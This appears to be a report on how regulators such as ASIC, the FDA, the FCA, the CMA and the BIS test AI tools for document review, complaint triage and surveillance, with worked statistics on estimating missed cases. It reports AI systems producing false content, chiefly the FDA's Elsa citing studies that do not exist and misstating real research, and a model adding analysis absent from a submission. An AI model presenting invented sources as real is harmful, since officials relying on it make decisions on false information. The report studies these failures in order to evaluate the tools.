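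Bank examiners may similarly disagree about whether a recovery plan is credible. If a single examiner writes the reference answers, a tool's score measures how closely its answers match that examiner's. The test would be more reliable if examiners discussed the plans in pairs and kept only the answers they were confident in, but this would remove the borderline plans, where supervisors most need help.

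The models also had faults. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. The models favoured proposals that closely answered the original research question, despite instructions not to focus on this. A tool for reviewing recovery plans might similarly favour a plan that repeats the regulator's headings over one that would work.

Readers of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that the people, unlike the models, had discussed their judgements. One reader estimated that each person spent only about ten minutes on a proposal. Someone replying for the team conceded that it might be fairer to say that models did worse than pairs of researchers who had talked. That correction is reasonable, and it leaves open whether several models would do better if they discussed their judgements too.

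Mistakes are easier to catch when a task has a measurable score. Anthropic, which makes Claude, built AI agents that try to correct faults in other models, and it uses an objective benchmark to check whether each fix works. It considers this work comparatively safe to automate, citing Bowkis and colleagues (2026), who argue that an automated researcher can be dangerous where flawed human judgement lets its errors pass. A regulator therefore shouldn't take a tool's success at extracting capital ratios as evidence that it can judge a plan.

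Some supervisory work is easier to check than others. Anyone with the accounts can check whether a capital ratio is right. The credibility of a recovery plan is harder to check, much like the merit of a research proposal, because experts disagree about it and, if the bank stays healthy for 20 years, nobody learns whether the plan would have saved it.

Supervisors also have powers that a judge in an experiment lacks. In the bond example, the supervisor could demand the legal advice the bank received on clause 7, interview its treasurer, and penalise the bank for a misleading answer. So the critic is useful if it raises a question worth asking, even if it doesn't win the argument. If it is wrong about clause 19, the authority and the bank lose a few hours of lawyers' time. This is a good reason to expect critics to be more useful in supervision than the experiments suggest. These powers don't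 help with missed cases, though, because nothing would prompt the supervisor to ask.

### The case for outside checks

Under all these methods the regulator still controls the checking. It writes the questions, decides the reference answers, sets the pass mark and chooses who sees the result. The DRCF values its members' frameworks partly because they help technical teams discuss a model's performance internally. Its article doesn't give any tool's score or pass mark.

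People who want outside checks see a conflict of interest when regulators test their own tools. The managers who test a tool may also have chosen it, paid for it and told ministers how many hours it would save. A failed test would embarrass them immediately, while a case the tool misses may never come to light. The supervised firm's customers bear most of the loss from a missed case, whereas a bank with poor fraud software loses some of its own money.

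This can happen without bad faith. Staff who built a tool will naturally test it for the failures they thought of while building it. If a 90% pass mark would delay the launch by six months, a manager can easily persuade colleagues that 85% is enough.

Regulators already require a payment company's assurance report to come from an external auditor because they don't want to rely on the company's own account. Mills advises that the FCA's AI should meet the standards the FCA expects of firms, which could support an outside audit of the FCA's tools too.

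Auditors, courts and legislators would each check something different. An auditor could ask for the tool's logs and have someone read a sample of the reports it did not flag. A court could make the regulator explain a decision, but only after somebody brought a case, usually a firm objecting to a penalty. Courts would therefore tend to hear about false alarms rather than missed cases, because customers harmed by a missed case seldom know that a tool had passed the firm's report. Legislators could question regulators' leaders and require regulators to publish error rates, but they would depend on others to check those rates.

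Regulators can reply that much of the material is confidential. A leaked recovery plan could frighten depositors into withdrawing their money. Complaints may identify employees who reported their own firm. If the test questions became public, firms could learn which wording passes. These are good reasons not to publish the documents, but weaker reasons to keep auditors out. An auditor can work on the authority's premises under the same secrecy rules as its staff and publish only the error rates. Banks' own auditors already handle similarly sensitive material.

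The objection about expertise is harder to answer. To decide whether clause 7 narrows the capital rule, an auditor needs experts in bank capital, and most of them work for regulators, banks or firms that advise banks. An adviser with bank clients also has a conflict of interest. Without such experts, a general auditor could confirm that the regulator ran a test, set a threshold and had someone sign the result, but could not tell whether the reference answers were right.

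Other regulators have the expertise to check the results, and the DRCF's members already review one another's work. They have less of a stake in a particular tool than the authority that bought it. But they may use the same supplier, and they all benefit if the public believes that regulators' AI works.

Outside bodies would also struggle to keep up with changes to the models. Suppliers replace models every few months, so an audit finished in March may describe a tool that the authority no longer uses in October. An outside body would therefore do better to check the regulator's testing than to replace it. It could keep a set of test documents that the tool's builders have never seen and run each new version on them. It could also hire retired examiners to read reports that the tool did not flag. In the earlier example, they would have to read about 300 reports to find three missed cases.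 At a day per report, that is well over a year's work for one examiner, and legislators would have to decide who pays for it.

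## How well models review documents compared with staff

Retired examiners who reread the reports a tool had passed could find breaches it missed, but they couldn't tell whether the regulator's own staff would have missed fewer. Finding that out requires giving staff and a model the same documents and marking both sets of work. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates companies, markets and financial services, did this in early 2024, and its staff did much better than the model. That model is now very old, though, and the newer evidence is of a different kind.

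### The Australian trial

ASIC hired Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing business, to run the trial between 15 January and 16 February 2024. The documents were public submissions to a parliamentary inquiry into audit and consultancy firms. The submissions were voluntary, unlike filings, but some came from firms, which presumably had a stake in the outcome. ASIC's data specialists took part, and its regulatory reform team supplied subject knowledge, according to interest.co.nz's *The Australian Securities and Investment Commission assessed if GenAI is good*.

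The team compared several models and chose Llama2-70B, which Meta had released in 2023. According to Language Log's *Australian government assessment of AI vs. human performance*, the model then received five submissions, with instructions to summarise them, focusing on mentions of ASIC, recommendations and references to more regulation, and to give page references and context. Johnson's *Government test shows humans far outperforming AI* (2024) reports that ASIC staff did the same task from the same instructions.

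Five ASIC employees marked the summaries without knowing that a model had written some of them. The staff's summaries earned 61 of 75 points (81%) and the model's earned 35 (47%), according to Information Age's *Humans outperform AI in Australian govt trial* (2024). *GenAI summarising may lead to more work* (Wright, 2024) gives the marks on three criteria, each worth 15 points. Subtracting these from the totals gives the remaining marks.

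| Criterion | Staff | Llama2-70B | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence and consistency | 12 | 10 | 15 |
| Identifying recommendations on how to regulate conflicts of interest | 8 | 5 | 15 |
| Summarising mentions of ASIC, with brief context | 15 | 5 | 15 |
| All other criteria together | 26 | 15 | 30 |
| Total | 61 | 35 | 75 |

The model wrote almost as coherently as the staff. Its worst result was on mentions of ASIC, which accounted for ten of the 26 points by which it trailed them. This matters for supervision because finding and explaining every passage about one organisation is close to what an examiner does when looking for an auditor's reservations. AWS observed that summarising a document seems simple to a person but involves several separate tasks, and that the model did some well and others poorly.

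The assessors thought that staff had also done a mediocre job of reporting what the submissions recommended, and gave them eight out of 15. An authority that used such summaries as its reference answers would mark a tool wrong for including a recommendation that staff had overlooked.

### What the assessors objected to

The assessors' comments, which interest.co.nz quotes at length, include both false alarms and missed material. One submission did not mention ASIC, and the staff summary correctly reported this, but the model supplied analysis that wasn't in the document. In another case, the model missed much of the commentary on ASIC, including a passage on page 4 under the heading "corporate regulator". A search for the word "ASIC" might also have missed that passage, which is one reason to use a language model.

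The model also listed recommendations from an attachment as the submission's own. It mistook legal professional privilege, the right to keep legal advice confidential, for a conflict of interest, and then repeated the same points as references to more regulation of auditors and consultants. A reader who saw the points twice might have thought they were especially important to the firm.

Several comments were about emphasis. One summary opened with a minor recommendation on government procurement, which was not the focus of the submission or the inquiry. Another left out the firm's central point. One assessor expected a summary to include the 11 key points set out in the submission, but it was not that detailed. Summaries like these can give an official the wrong idea of what a firm wants, even if every sentence is accurate.

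Joe Longo, then ASIC's chair, told senators that the model's summary "wasn't misleading, but it was bland". But AWS recorded in its draft report that some of the summaries contained misleading information. A reader who doesn't have the original to check against will notice that a summary is bland but not that it is misleading.

The assessors generally agreed that the model's output could create more work, because staff would have to check the facts or because the original submission presented the information better. One assessor would have gone straight back to the submission. Officials who skipped the checking would rely on summaries that the assessors had given less than half of the available points.

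### How much weight the trial can bear

AWS warned that it had tested only one model at one point in time, with prompts written for one kind of inquiry. ASIC added that the team had spent only a week improving the model's instructions and settings. AWS also found that specific instructions produced better summaries than general ones, so a longer trial would probably have narrowed the gap between the model and staff, though nobody knows by how much.

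Llama 2 could take in only about 3,000 words at a time, including its instructions, so software had to split longer documents or select passages from them. This may explain some of the missed commentary and poor emphasis, since a model that receives page 4 separately from page 1 has little basis for deciding which is more important. Current models can take in hundreds of pages at once.

Five documents is also a very small sample, so one unusually confusing attachment could have lowered the model's score considerably. The scores measure how good the assessors thought the summaries were, so they don't show how many false statements the model made per page or what share of the important passages it left out. A regulator could not use them to estimate how many breaches the same model would miss in 1,000 assurance reports.

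The blind marking was imperfect. Once the assessors learned that a model had written some of the summaries, three of the five said they had suspected it. They may have marked those summaries down for sounding like a machine, but the wordiness that made them suspicious may also have been a good reason to give fewer points.

AWS had a commercial interest in the test because it sells AI services and had a competing model, Titan. But ASIC's employees did the marking, and a company that wants regulators to buy AI has little to gain from a report in which AI does badly. AWS's interest is easier to see in the report's prediction that future models would do better, though that prediction was correct.

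Another company, Anyscale, tested the same model and got a different result. Its *LLM-based summarization* found that Llama 2 70B matched legislative interns at summarising bills, and that OpenAI's GPT-4 did better than both. Anyscale sells software for running AI models, so it had an interest in a good result. Still, the two findings are compatible, because interns are easier to match than a regulator's specialists, and a bill states its purpose more plainly than a firm's submission does. A claim that a model "matches staff" is therefore of little use unless it specifies which staff and which documents.

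Emmanuelle Walkowiak, an economist at RMIT University in Melbourne, pointed out to Information Age that the Australian trial didn't test officials working with the model. Most regulators propose that arrangement. Staff given a poor summary and the original document might have done better than staff working without the model, or they might have copied the model's mistakes.

The result is now mainly of historical interest. It shows that a leading open model of 2023, after a week's preparation, summarised submissions much worse than ASIC's staff did. Regulators can still use the list of mistakes to decide what to test: whether a model invents content when the right answer is "nothing", how it handles material from attachments, and whether it gives prominence to minor points. Such mistakes didn't disappear immediately with stronger models. When interest.co.nz asked a later version, Llama 3.1,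 to summarise its article on the trial, the summary was mostly right but described Llama 2 as Amazon's model, an error that only readers who already knew who made Llama 2 would have noticed.

### What ASIC did next

ASIC shelved the summarising tool immediately after the pilot, according to FST Media's *ASIC’s GenAI experiment fails to pass muster*, but it still uses AI. Its *Artificial intelligence transparency statement*, last revised in February 2026, lists uses that include extracting information from documents, detecting fraud and making recommendations to human decision-makers. An internal AI board approves each use, and each has a named owner. ASIC promises human review or oversight before it takes any action.

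ASIC has since set out plans, in its *Corporate Plan 2026–27* (2026), to use generative AI, along with social media monitoring and analysis across markets, to look for AI-driven manipulation and misinformation. It also plans to modernise how it sorts reports of misconduct, according to Starling Insights.

In its statement, ASIC mentions regular evaluation of performance but gives no results. The 2024 trial would take fairly little work to repeat, since the submissions are public and the staff summaries already exist. However, a newer model's training data may include the submissions, and perhaps articles about the trial. ASIC could avoid this problem by adding five recent documents that could not be in that data.

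### Invented studies at the US medicines regulator

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave its assistant, Elsa, to far more staff than took part in ASIC's trial. It launched the tool in June 2025 to summarise side-effect reports, compare drug labels, review clinical trial plans and identify sites to inspect first. Officials told an industry meeting that month that they had taken critical steps to prevent hallucination, according to RAPS's *FDA says Elsa can't hallucinate, unlikely to ever* (2025).

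Within weeks, however, CNN reported that Elsa was producing references to studies that did not exist, according to three FDA employees (NBC Palm Springs, 2025). The Decoder's *FDA is using an AI system that staff say frequently invents* quotes one employee as saying that Elsa "hallucinates confidently" and that anything staff lacked time to double-check was "unreliable". Staff also said that Elsa misrepresented real research.

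Three of the six current and former employees CNN spoke to had found Elsa helpful for work such as meeting notes and summaries, according to Slashdot's *FDA's New Drug Approval AI Is Generating Fake Studies*. Their accounts are consistent with the complaints, because people who attended a meeting can easily spot a mistake in its notes, but a reviewer who asks for studies on a drug's effect on the liver usually doesn't know which ones exist.

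FDA spokesman William Maloney said CNN had mischaracterised the information the agency gave it, according to Gizmodo. Jeremy Walsh, the FDA's head of AI, conceded that Elsa could "potentially hallucinate", like other language models. Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, said staff didn't have to use AI. That limits the damage, but Elsa can still mislead reviewers who choose to use it.

Six people's accounts can show that a fault exists, but not how often it occurs. Employees who talk to journalists may also be unusually unhappy with the tool. Even so, the reports are hard to dismiss, because the fault is specific and easy to verify. A reviewer can search a medical research database for a title and find that no such paper exists. Misreported results from a real study are more dangerous, because the title is in the database and the reviewer has to read the paper to find the mistake.

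NBC Palm Springs reported that Elsa could not access many of the documents reviewers need to judge whether a drug or device is safe and effective. This design limitation may have contributed to the invented studies, because a model without the relevant study is more likely to make one up.

The FDA has since released three more versions of the system and switched its underlying model from Anthropic's Claude to Google's Gemini, according to *US Food and Drug Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory Review* (Athni, 2026). In the earlier versions, staff had to gather documents and load them by hand. Version 4.0, released on 6 May 2026, works with a new platform called HALO that combines more than 40 FDA data systems, so a reviewer assessing an implant can search earlier applications, trial results and injury reports together. Character recognition makes old scanned files searchable.

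These changes should reduce invented references, but Athni warns that errors in finding or combining data can now spread through a whole review. If the search brings up the wrong trial and the model uses its results in a summary, a chart and a draft conclusion, a reviewer might take the agreement among the three as confirmation.

Elsa's model and its access to data have changed since the complaints of July 2025, so those complaints are poor evidence of how it works now. But there is no good evidence that it has improved. Athni's account contains no accuracy figures for any version, and the benefits it describes are mostly ones that the new system "may" or "could" bring. The FDA could learn a lot by having reviewers check the references in 200 randomly chosen answers. If they found no invented studies, the true rate could still be as high as one answer in 70, which would be tolerable for drafting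 a letter but worrying for a review of a drug's side effects.

### Comparing bond contracts with capital rules

*Supervisory screening with large language models* (August 2026) reports a much more careful test of a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro. Three researchers used the model to run the BIS procedure for comparing banks' loss-absorbing Additional Tier 1 bonds with the capital rules.

The researchers gave the model the full set of rules, one prospectus and a long instruction. The instruction appears in condensed form in an annex by Perez-Cruz, Rishabh and Uchil, *Online annex for BIS Bulletin no 134*. It required the model to read both documents in full, use no outside knowledge and copy out the relevant passages word for word. For each difference, the model had to explain how it would matter when the bank was under stress. It also had to classify the difference as one of five types:

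- a narrowing, where the prospectus applies a rule in fewer circumstances
- an expansion, where it applies a rule more widely
- an omission of part of the rule
- an ambiguity
- a contradiction.

Some of the differences were small. One rule required a write-down without delay and in all cases within a month. One prospectus left out only "without delay", and another left out only the one-month limit. The researchers stress that such a difference is not necessarily a breach, because the contract may use an option that the rules allow, or the law may apply even without the missing words.

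Because the model's answers vary, the researchers ran each comparison five times, without giving any run the results of the others. They did this for ten large European banks: six in the European Union, three in Britain and one in Switzerland. The 50 runs produced 576 findings, or about 12 each. Merging findings that described the same difference left 193.

| Number of runs in which a difference appeared | Differences |
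|---|---|
| One | 56 |
| Two | 31 |
| Three | 27 |
| Four | 34 |
| Five | 45 |

The researchers kept the 79 differences that appeared in at least four runs, an average of eight per bank. About two-thirds concerned the conditions under which a bond starts to absorb losses. If the important differences are among those kept, a supervisor could save a lot of reading by starting with about eight pairs of short passages per bank instead of a whole prospectus and rulebook.

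The cut-off removed 114 differences, well over half of the total. Some were probably misreadings or trivial points, but a difference may appear in only one run because it is subtle. Agreement between runs shows only that the model is consistent. Some of the clear examples that Perez-Cruz and colleagues chose to illustrate the five types fell below the cut-off. The procedure ranks differences by how often they recur, so a supervisor with more time could read further down the list.

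### Two bonds with known trouble

The researchers also tried the procedure on two banks whose bonds later led to legal disputes. Swiss rules required Credit Suisse's bonds to permit a write-down before the bank received public support, at the latest. The bank's 2014 prospectus added the condition that the support had to improve the bank's capital adequacy, or be about to do so. An emergency loan, for example, might not meet this condition, because it gives a bank cash but does not by itself add to its capital. The model flagged the condition as a narrowing of the Swiss requirement in all five runs.

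The condition became important in March 2023, when Credit Suisse received emergency liquidity and the Swiss supervisor ordered a write-down of about 16.5 billion francs of its bonds. The supervisor treated the liquidity as meeting the contract's terms. Bondholders disagreed, and their legal challenge was still under way when the researchers wrote.

The second test used three bonds issued by Yes Bank in India. The prospectus for the 2013 bond required shareholders to absorb losses first. India's central bank dropped that requirement in 2015, and the bonds issued in 2016 and 2017 followed the new rule. When the researchers compared all three with the rules in force in 2020, the model flagged the 2013 bond as contradicting them in all five runs and did not report the same problem for the other two. It was therefore responding to a real difference between otherwise similar contracts. That difference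 mattered in March 2020, when investors lost 84 billion rupees (about $1.1 billion) on the later bonds while the 2013 bond survived.

The 2013 bond complied with the rules when Yes Bank issued it, so an official would have been mistaken to treat the flag as evidence of wrongdoing. The flag was still useful to a supervisor, because the bond would not have behaved as expected under the current rules.

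A model trained on news articles might report these disputes from memory, so the researchers removed names, dates and other identifying details. They then edited the documents to remove the difference between the prospectus and the rule, first by changing the prospectus to match the rule and then by changing the rule to match the prospectus. They left the banks' names in these edited versions to make the test harder, since a model relying on memory might still report the famous problem. With either edit, the model stopped reporting the problem for both banks.

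This is strong evidence that the findings depended on the text, but it doesn't fully rule out help from the model's training data. A model trained on material about the Credit Suisse dispute might examine the public-support clause more closely and then correctly report whether it differed from the rule. It would pass the test with the edited documents but could still overlook an equally important clause that had never been in the news. The researchers also wrote their instruction with hindsight, telling the model to sort its findings under four headings, two of which covered the issues in these disputes. Those headings were sensible for this type of bond, but a supervisor in 2014 might have chosen different ones.

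### What the BIS test leaves unmeasured

No panel of experts judged which of the 79 differences were material, meaning important enough to affect a supervisor's decision. If only eight were, a supervisor would find about one useful item per bank and discard the rest, whereas 60 would suggest serious problems in these contracts. No one independently read the ten prospectuses to find important differences the model had missed, either. The test therefore measures neither precision nor recall, and it doesn't compare the model with supervisors doing the same job.

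The researchers acknowledge this and want regulators to test the procedure, before using it routinely, on pairs of documents that supervisors and lawyers have assessed independently. The results would help an authority decide how many runs must agree before it acts on a finding, and how much of each prospectus staff still need to read.

As a cheaper first step, a lawyer could insert differences into the documents instead of removing known ones, for example by adding a condition to a clause that currently matches the rule. If the lawyer made 50 such changes across ten prospectuses, the authority would know exactly what the model should find. It could give the same documents to examiners and compare the two scores, as ASIC did. Inserted differences may be easier to spot than those a bank's lawyers wrote on purpose, so both scores would probably be too high. But a model that missed ten of the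 50 would clearly not be ready to replace a full reading.

### How much of the early shortfall remains

The Australian result is no longer a good guide to how well models find and compare passages. Llama 2 scored five out of 15 for summarising mentions of a single organisation in public submissions. GPT-5.5 Pro located the relevant clause in a long legal contract and matched it with the right rule in every run of both historical tests. The tasks and scoring differ, so the results don't show how large the improvement is, but it is unreasonable to expect a current model to fail the way a 2023 model did. When staff have no time to compare a prospectus with the rules line by line, a list like the BIS researchers' is probably better than a quick skim.

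The evidence that models have improved is weaker when the task is deciding what is important. ASIC's assessors complained about this more than about grammar or fluency, and the BIS researchers left such decisions to experts. In Baig and colleagues' comparison of research proposals, the best model agreed with experts' choices less often than other researchers did. Bank supervisors' judgement is a different skill, but it also involves weighing things that a document does not state. It is reasonable to have a current model find the clause about public support and an experienced official decide whether it is a threat.

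How easily staff can detect invented content depends heavily on the system. The BIS procedure makes the model quote both documents, so an official can quickly check that the quotes appear in them. Elsa's early users, by contrast, had to search for studies that might not exist.

Staff have not been shown to be better than models at every part of document review. In a trial of summarising a small set of public documents, ASIC staff earned barely half the points for identifying recommendations. A current model might beat that score and still leave out important recommendations, so the regulator would still need a way to find what the model missed.

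## Complaint triage and surveillance: counting the cases a model misses

Complaint triage and surveillance produce a list of complaints, websites or trades ranked by urgency, and staff work down it until they run out of time. A serious complaint near the bottom may wait months for a reader or never get one. In document review, by contrast, an official usually knows which document the model has read and can go back to it.

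In the earlier example, 40 of the 1,000 assurance reports contained evidence of a breach. Serious complaints are likely to be a smaller share of a much larger number of documents, which makes the missed ones harder to count.

### What a random check can find

Suppose an authority receives 10,000 complaints in a year and 100 are serious, such as one from a customer whose bank has locked her out of her savings. The authority's tool has a recall of 90%, so it flags 90 of the serious complaints. It also flags 5% of the other 9,900, which adds 495 false alarms. Staff who read all 585 flagged complaints find a serious one in every six or seven, compared with one in 100 if they read at random, so they will probably think the tool works well.

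The ten missed cases are among the 9,415 complaints that the tool did not flag. If staff read 500 of these at random, they have about a 42% chance of finding at least one missed case. Each missed case has a 94.7% chance of staying out of the sample, so the chance that all ten stay out is about 58% (0.947¹⁰).

More often than not, then, the check finds no missed cases. That result is compatible with a miss rate of about 0.6%, or some 56 of the 9,415 cases, because a sample of 500 would still include none of those 56 about one time in twenty. A manager could therefore easily report that the tool misses nothing when it has found only 90 of 146 serious complaints, a recall of 62%.

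A bigger sample helps, and for complaints it may cost less than managers expect. The reading times below assume five minutes per complaint.

| Unflagged complaints read | Chance of finding at least one of the ten missed cases | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 42% | 42 hours |
| 1,000 | 67% | 83 hours |
| 2,440 | 95% | 203 hours |
| 5,000 | Over 99.9% | 417 hours |

The work in the third row would take one employee between five and six weeks. An authority that handles 10,000 complaints a year can probably spare that time when it introduces a tool, even if it could never spare enough to reread recovery plans on the same scale.

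Finding one missed case is easier than measuring recall. To show with 95% confidence that recall is at least 80%, staff would have to read about 1,150 unflagged complaints and find nothing serious. Because the unflagged complaints include ten serious ones, staff would find at least one nearly three times in four, and the tool would fail the test even though its recall is at least 80%. The authority could instead combine samples of 500 complaints a year over five years, which would give a 93% chance of finding at least one missed case, but by then the supplier will probably have replaced the model several times.

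### Looking where misses are likely

Staff can find more missed cases for the same effort if they concentrate on the complaints most likely to contain them. Many tools give each complaint a score and flag those above a threshold. Suppose 1,000 of the unflagged complaints scored just below the threshold and include seven of the ten missed cases. If staff read 400 of the 1,000, plus 100 from the other 8,415, their chance of finding at least one missed case rises from 42% to over 97%.

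To estimate how many cases the model missed, staff have to weight the two groups differently. They read 400 of the 1,000 complaints in the first group, so each missed case they found there stands for two and a half. Each one from the second group stands for about 84. If staff pooled the two groups and applied the combined rate to all 9,415 complaints, they would greatly overstate the number missed.

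The bigger weakness is that this method relies on the tool's own scores. It works well for complaints that scored just below the threshold for flagging, but badly for those with very low scores. In the example, the chance of finding any of the three missed cases in the low-scoring group is under 4%. An authority should therefore also choose some complaints for reasons unrelated to the score, such as that the customer has written twice, the product was launched this year or the letter is in poor English. Some of the sample should still be random, because nobody can list every reason a tool might go wrong.

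Regulators can also estimate recall by giving the tool old complaints that staff know were serious. If it flags 90 out of 100, its true recall on complaints of that kind is probably between 83% and 94%. This takes far less reading than searching through the complaints it didn't flag. But somebody noticed all of these old complaints at the time, so the test leaves out the kind that people overlook too.

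### Triage tools and the complaints they sort

Italy's central bank receives about as many complaints as in the example. Banca d'Italia's *Relazione sugli esposti dei clienti delle banche e delle finanziarie* (2025) counts more than 11,800 about banks and finance companies in 2024, up 5% from 2023. At five minutes each, one person could read all of them in about six months. An authority with that many complaints could use a tool to decide the order of reading and still have a person read every one. A case the tool missed would then be read late, which is a much smaller failure than not being read at all, though the delay could still be serious for someone who can't pay the rent.

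The increase came mainly from customers whose cards or online payment services had stopped working. A triage tool trained on the previous year's complaints would have had fewer examples of these, and an authority that tested it only on the same year's complaints might not find out how well it handled them.

The OECD's *Approaches by Italian financial authorities to promote safe AI deployment* describes six supervisory tools that Italy's central bank uses regularly, in areas including consumer protection. Italy's insurance regulator, IVASS, has tried using AI to classify complaints so that they are easier to handle. In developing such tools, it has struggled mainly to find skilled staff and to make room for experiments among other priorities. Both problems would also make it hard to spare people to read the complaints that a model doesn't flag.

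AI is also changing how people write complaints. The Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between British customers and financial firms, told the Mills Review that AI had probably contributed to up to 35% of the replies it receives to its initial assessments. That estimate comes from a small sample of replies in disputes already under way, so the share among new complaints could be quite different. Some submissions written with AI are far too long or incoherent, and some cite laws or past decisions that do not exist. A triage tool tested on letters that people wrote themselves may do worse on these. It may rate a trivial complaint as serious because the letter cites several laws, or miss a serious one because the letter mentions the missing money only after many pages.

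### The claim of no missed cases

The FCA has tried a much smaller model for sorting records. Greenberg's *FCA and Malted AI Small Language Model Experiment “Extremely Encouraging”* describes a prototype that the regulator built with Malted AI, an Edinburgh start-up, in an experiment that began in 2025. The prototype has 400 million parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, while Llama2-70B, the model in the Australian trial, has 70 billion. The team trained the prototype on 10,000 records and ran it in an environment that gave the researchers full control over the data.

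The prototype does multilabel classification, so it can attach several labels to one record. One complaint might be about a delayed payment, come from a vulnerable customer and suggest fraud. Such a classifier usually scores each label, and software applies the label if its score passes a threshold. An authority can set a low threshold where a miss would be dangerous, accepting the extra false alarms, and a higher one for routine matters. Greenberg reports that the experiment allowed the threshold to be matched to the risk in this way. The article gives vulnerability detection and customer routing as examples of the task but does not specify whether the 10,000 records were complaints.

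Iain Mackie, chief executive of the vendor, Malted, said the results showed "zero missed high risk classifications" and materially higher accuracy than a general language model given instructions for the same task. Edmund Towers, who heads the FCA's advanced analytics and data science units, gave the regulator's account in a LinkedIn post. In the passages Greenberg quotes, Towers calls the work a proof of concept and recommends small models as one part of a wider strategy.

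That claim means little without the number of high-risk records in the test. If there were 20 and the model caught them all, it could still miss up to 14% of such records in normal use. With 300, the limit would be about 1%. The false-alarm rate matters too, because any classifier will miss nothing if its threshold is low enough. Mackie's comparison with a general model suggests that the prototype did more than flag every record, but the size of its advantage over the general model depends on which model the team used and how carefully they wrote its instructions.

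A small specialised model can plausibly beat a larger general one. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Study* (2025) reports a relative accuracy gain of 38% for specialised models in legal and regulatory work, which could mean an increase from 60% to 83%, for example. The result comes from the school's Regulatory Genome Project, which develops such models, and general models have improved a great deal since September 2025. The reported gain is also in accuracy, which can be high even for a tool that misses most of the serious cases.

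### Agents that go shopping

Surveillance tools have to find their material before they can sort it. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has built AI agents that go through online purchases as a customer would and record what the sites show. The agents look for possible breaches of consumer law such as drip pricing, in which a business shows a low price and adds compulsory charges later. An agent might choose a driving lesson, note the first price, continue to the payment page and compare the two prices.

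The DRCF says this investment enabled the CMA to open investigations into eight businesses and send advisory letters to 100 others. The CMA's *AI and collusion* (2026) also mentions these actions in connection with the agents, and adds that such tools complement legal and economic analysis. But when the CMA first announced the actions in November 2025, it attributed them to a review of more than 400 businesses in 19 sectors and to additional monitoring, and did not mention AI. The published figures don't separate the agents' findings from those of staff, so it is unclear how much the agents contributed.

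Even if the agents found all 108 businesses, that figure would only show how many the CMA took action on. An advisory letter sets out a concern, and the CMA said at the time that it had not concluded that any of the eight businesses under investigation had broken the law. In April 2026 the AA, which owns two of the eight, admitted liability for leaving a compulsory £3 booking fee out of the upfront price at its AA and BSM driving schools. The CMA fined it £4.2 million and ordered refunds for more than 80,000 customers. Two confirmed cases, both involving the same owner, are too few to estimate precision and don't help to estimate recall.

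The CMA's totals for the first year of its new powers have the same limitation. *Direct consumer enforcement* (2026) lists investigations into 14 businesses, settlements with two, 157 advisory and warning letters and £4.7 million in fines. It also reports that 90% of the 54 firms that received letters about fake reviews later improved their policies. That is good evidence that letters change behaviour, but a cautious firm might revise its policy whether or not it had broken the law.

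The CMA could measure how many cases its agents miss with fairly little work. If all 108 businesses came from the review, roughly 300 others remain. If ten of these were using drip pricing unnoticed, staff who made trial purchases from 100 of the 300, chosen at random, would have a 98% chance of finding at least one. This check is much more powerful than the one for complaints because it covers a third of the remaining businesses. Staff would also have little trouble agreeing on the results, since they would only need to see whether the first price included any compulsory fees.

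Regulators could also check for missed cases using independent figures on how common a practice is. The CMA's announcement cites a report by the Department for Business and Trade that found drip pricing at 93% of the event-ticket businesses it reviewed, 69% of cinemas and 60% of gyms. If agents had flagged only a fifth of gyms, the CMA would have reason to suspect they had missed many cases. The two figures would need to be based on the same definition, though, because an added charge isn't always illegal.

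### Harder things to watch for

The FCA has run a short pilot on "sludge", website design that obstructs customers, for example by making a subscription hard to cancel. People normally look for it by clicking through each site. In the pilot, language models took on the roles of different consumers and carried out many such audits quickly. The DRCF also reports that the models needed careful instructions to produce consistent results, interpreted web pages imperfectly and still required human review.

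Reviewing the flagged websites would not reveal sites that a model had wrongly passed. For example, a model that works from a page's underlying code might easily find a cancellation link that the site shows in pale grey type below three offers to stay. The audit would then record cancellation as easy, although a real customer might give up. To find out how often this happens, the FCA could have people try to cancel on a sample of the sites that the models passed, using copies saved on the day of the audit because firms may later redesign their pages.

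The CMA gives businesses similar advice about their own AI agents. In its research paper *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), it warns that agents acting for customers can make errors and invent information, and recommends monitoring errors, complaints and unintended outcomes in real use. A regulator that uses its own agents to check those businesses has just as much reason to monitor them this way.

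For some surveillance, regulators have no complete list to sample from. The CMA knew which 400 or so businesses it was reviewing, but nobody has a list of every social media account that promotes investments. A regulator can randomly sample the posts its software collected and rejected, but not those it never collected. A tool could have excellent recall on the collected posts and still miss most of the illegal promotions online.

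Trading data gives regulators a complete list of trades, but it is often uncertain which ones broke the rules. Italy's securities regulator, CONSOB, has a prototype that uses two machine-learning methods to look for possible insider trading, according to the OECD. The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives, is also building AI to police its markets, as its chairman, Michael Selig, said in Law360's *CFTC's Selig Says Agency Is Building AI To Police Markets*. An official can look at a large purchase the day before a takeover announcement and still not know whether the buyer had inside information. Finding out usually takes an investigation, with phone records and interviews. A random check of 500 unflagged trades would therefore take far more work than a check of 500 complaints, and might leave many of the trades unresolved.

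### How missed cases distort later training and tests

If an authority investigates only the cases its tool flags, its records gradually fill with the kinds of problem the tool can already find. Those records affect both the training of later versions and the tests meant to show whether they have improved.

Suppose 85 of the 100 serious complaints are about locked accounts, a familiar problem, and 15 are about a new savings product that banks describe misleadingly. The tool flags all 85 but only five of the 15. Staff read the 585 flagged complaints and record 90 as serious. They close the other 9,415 without reading them, and the database lists those as "not serious".

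If the authority trains the next version on this database, the training data will include 15 serious complaints about the savings product, five labelled correctly and ten incorrectly. The new version will tend to learn that such complaints are usually harmless, and it may flag even fewer of them next year.

The database is equally misleading when used as a test. It lists 90 serious complaints, and the existing tool flagged every one, so the tool's measured recall is 100%. Suppose a competing supplier's tool flags all 100 serious complaints and produces the same 495 false alarms. The test would count the ten extra serious complaints as mistakes, so the better tool would score lower on precision and no higher on recall, and the authority might well reject it.

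Leaving unread complaints out of the database would remove the incorrect labels, but the existing tool would still score 90 out of 90. Medical researchers call a similar problem verification bias. If only patients with a positive screening test have a biopsy, the test will appear to miss almost no cancers.

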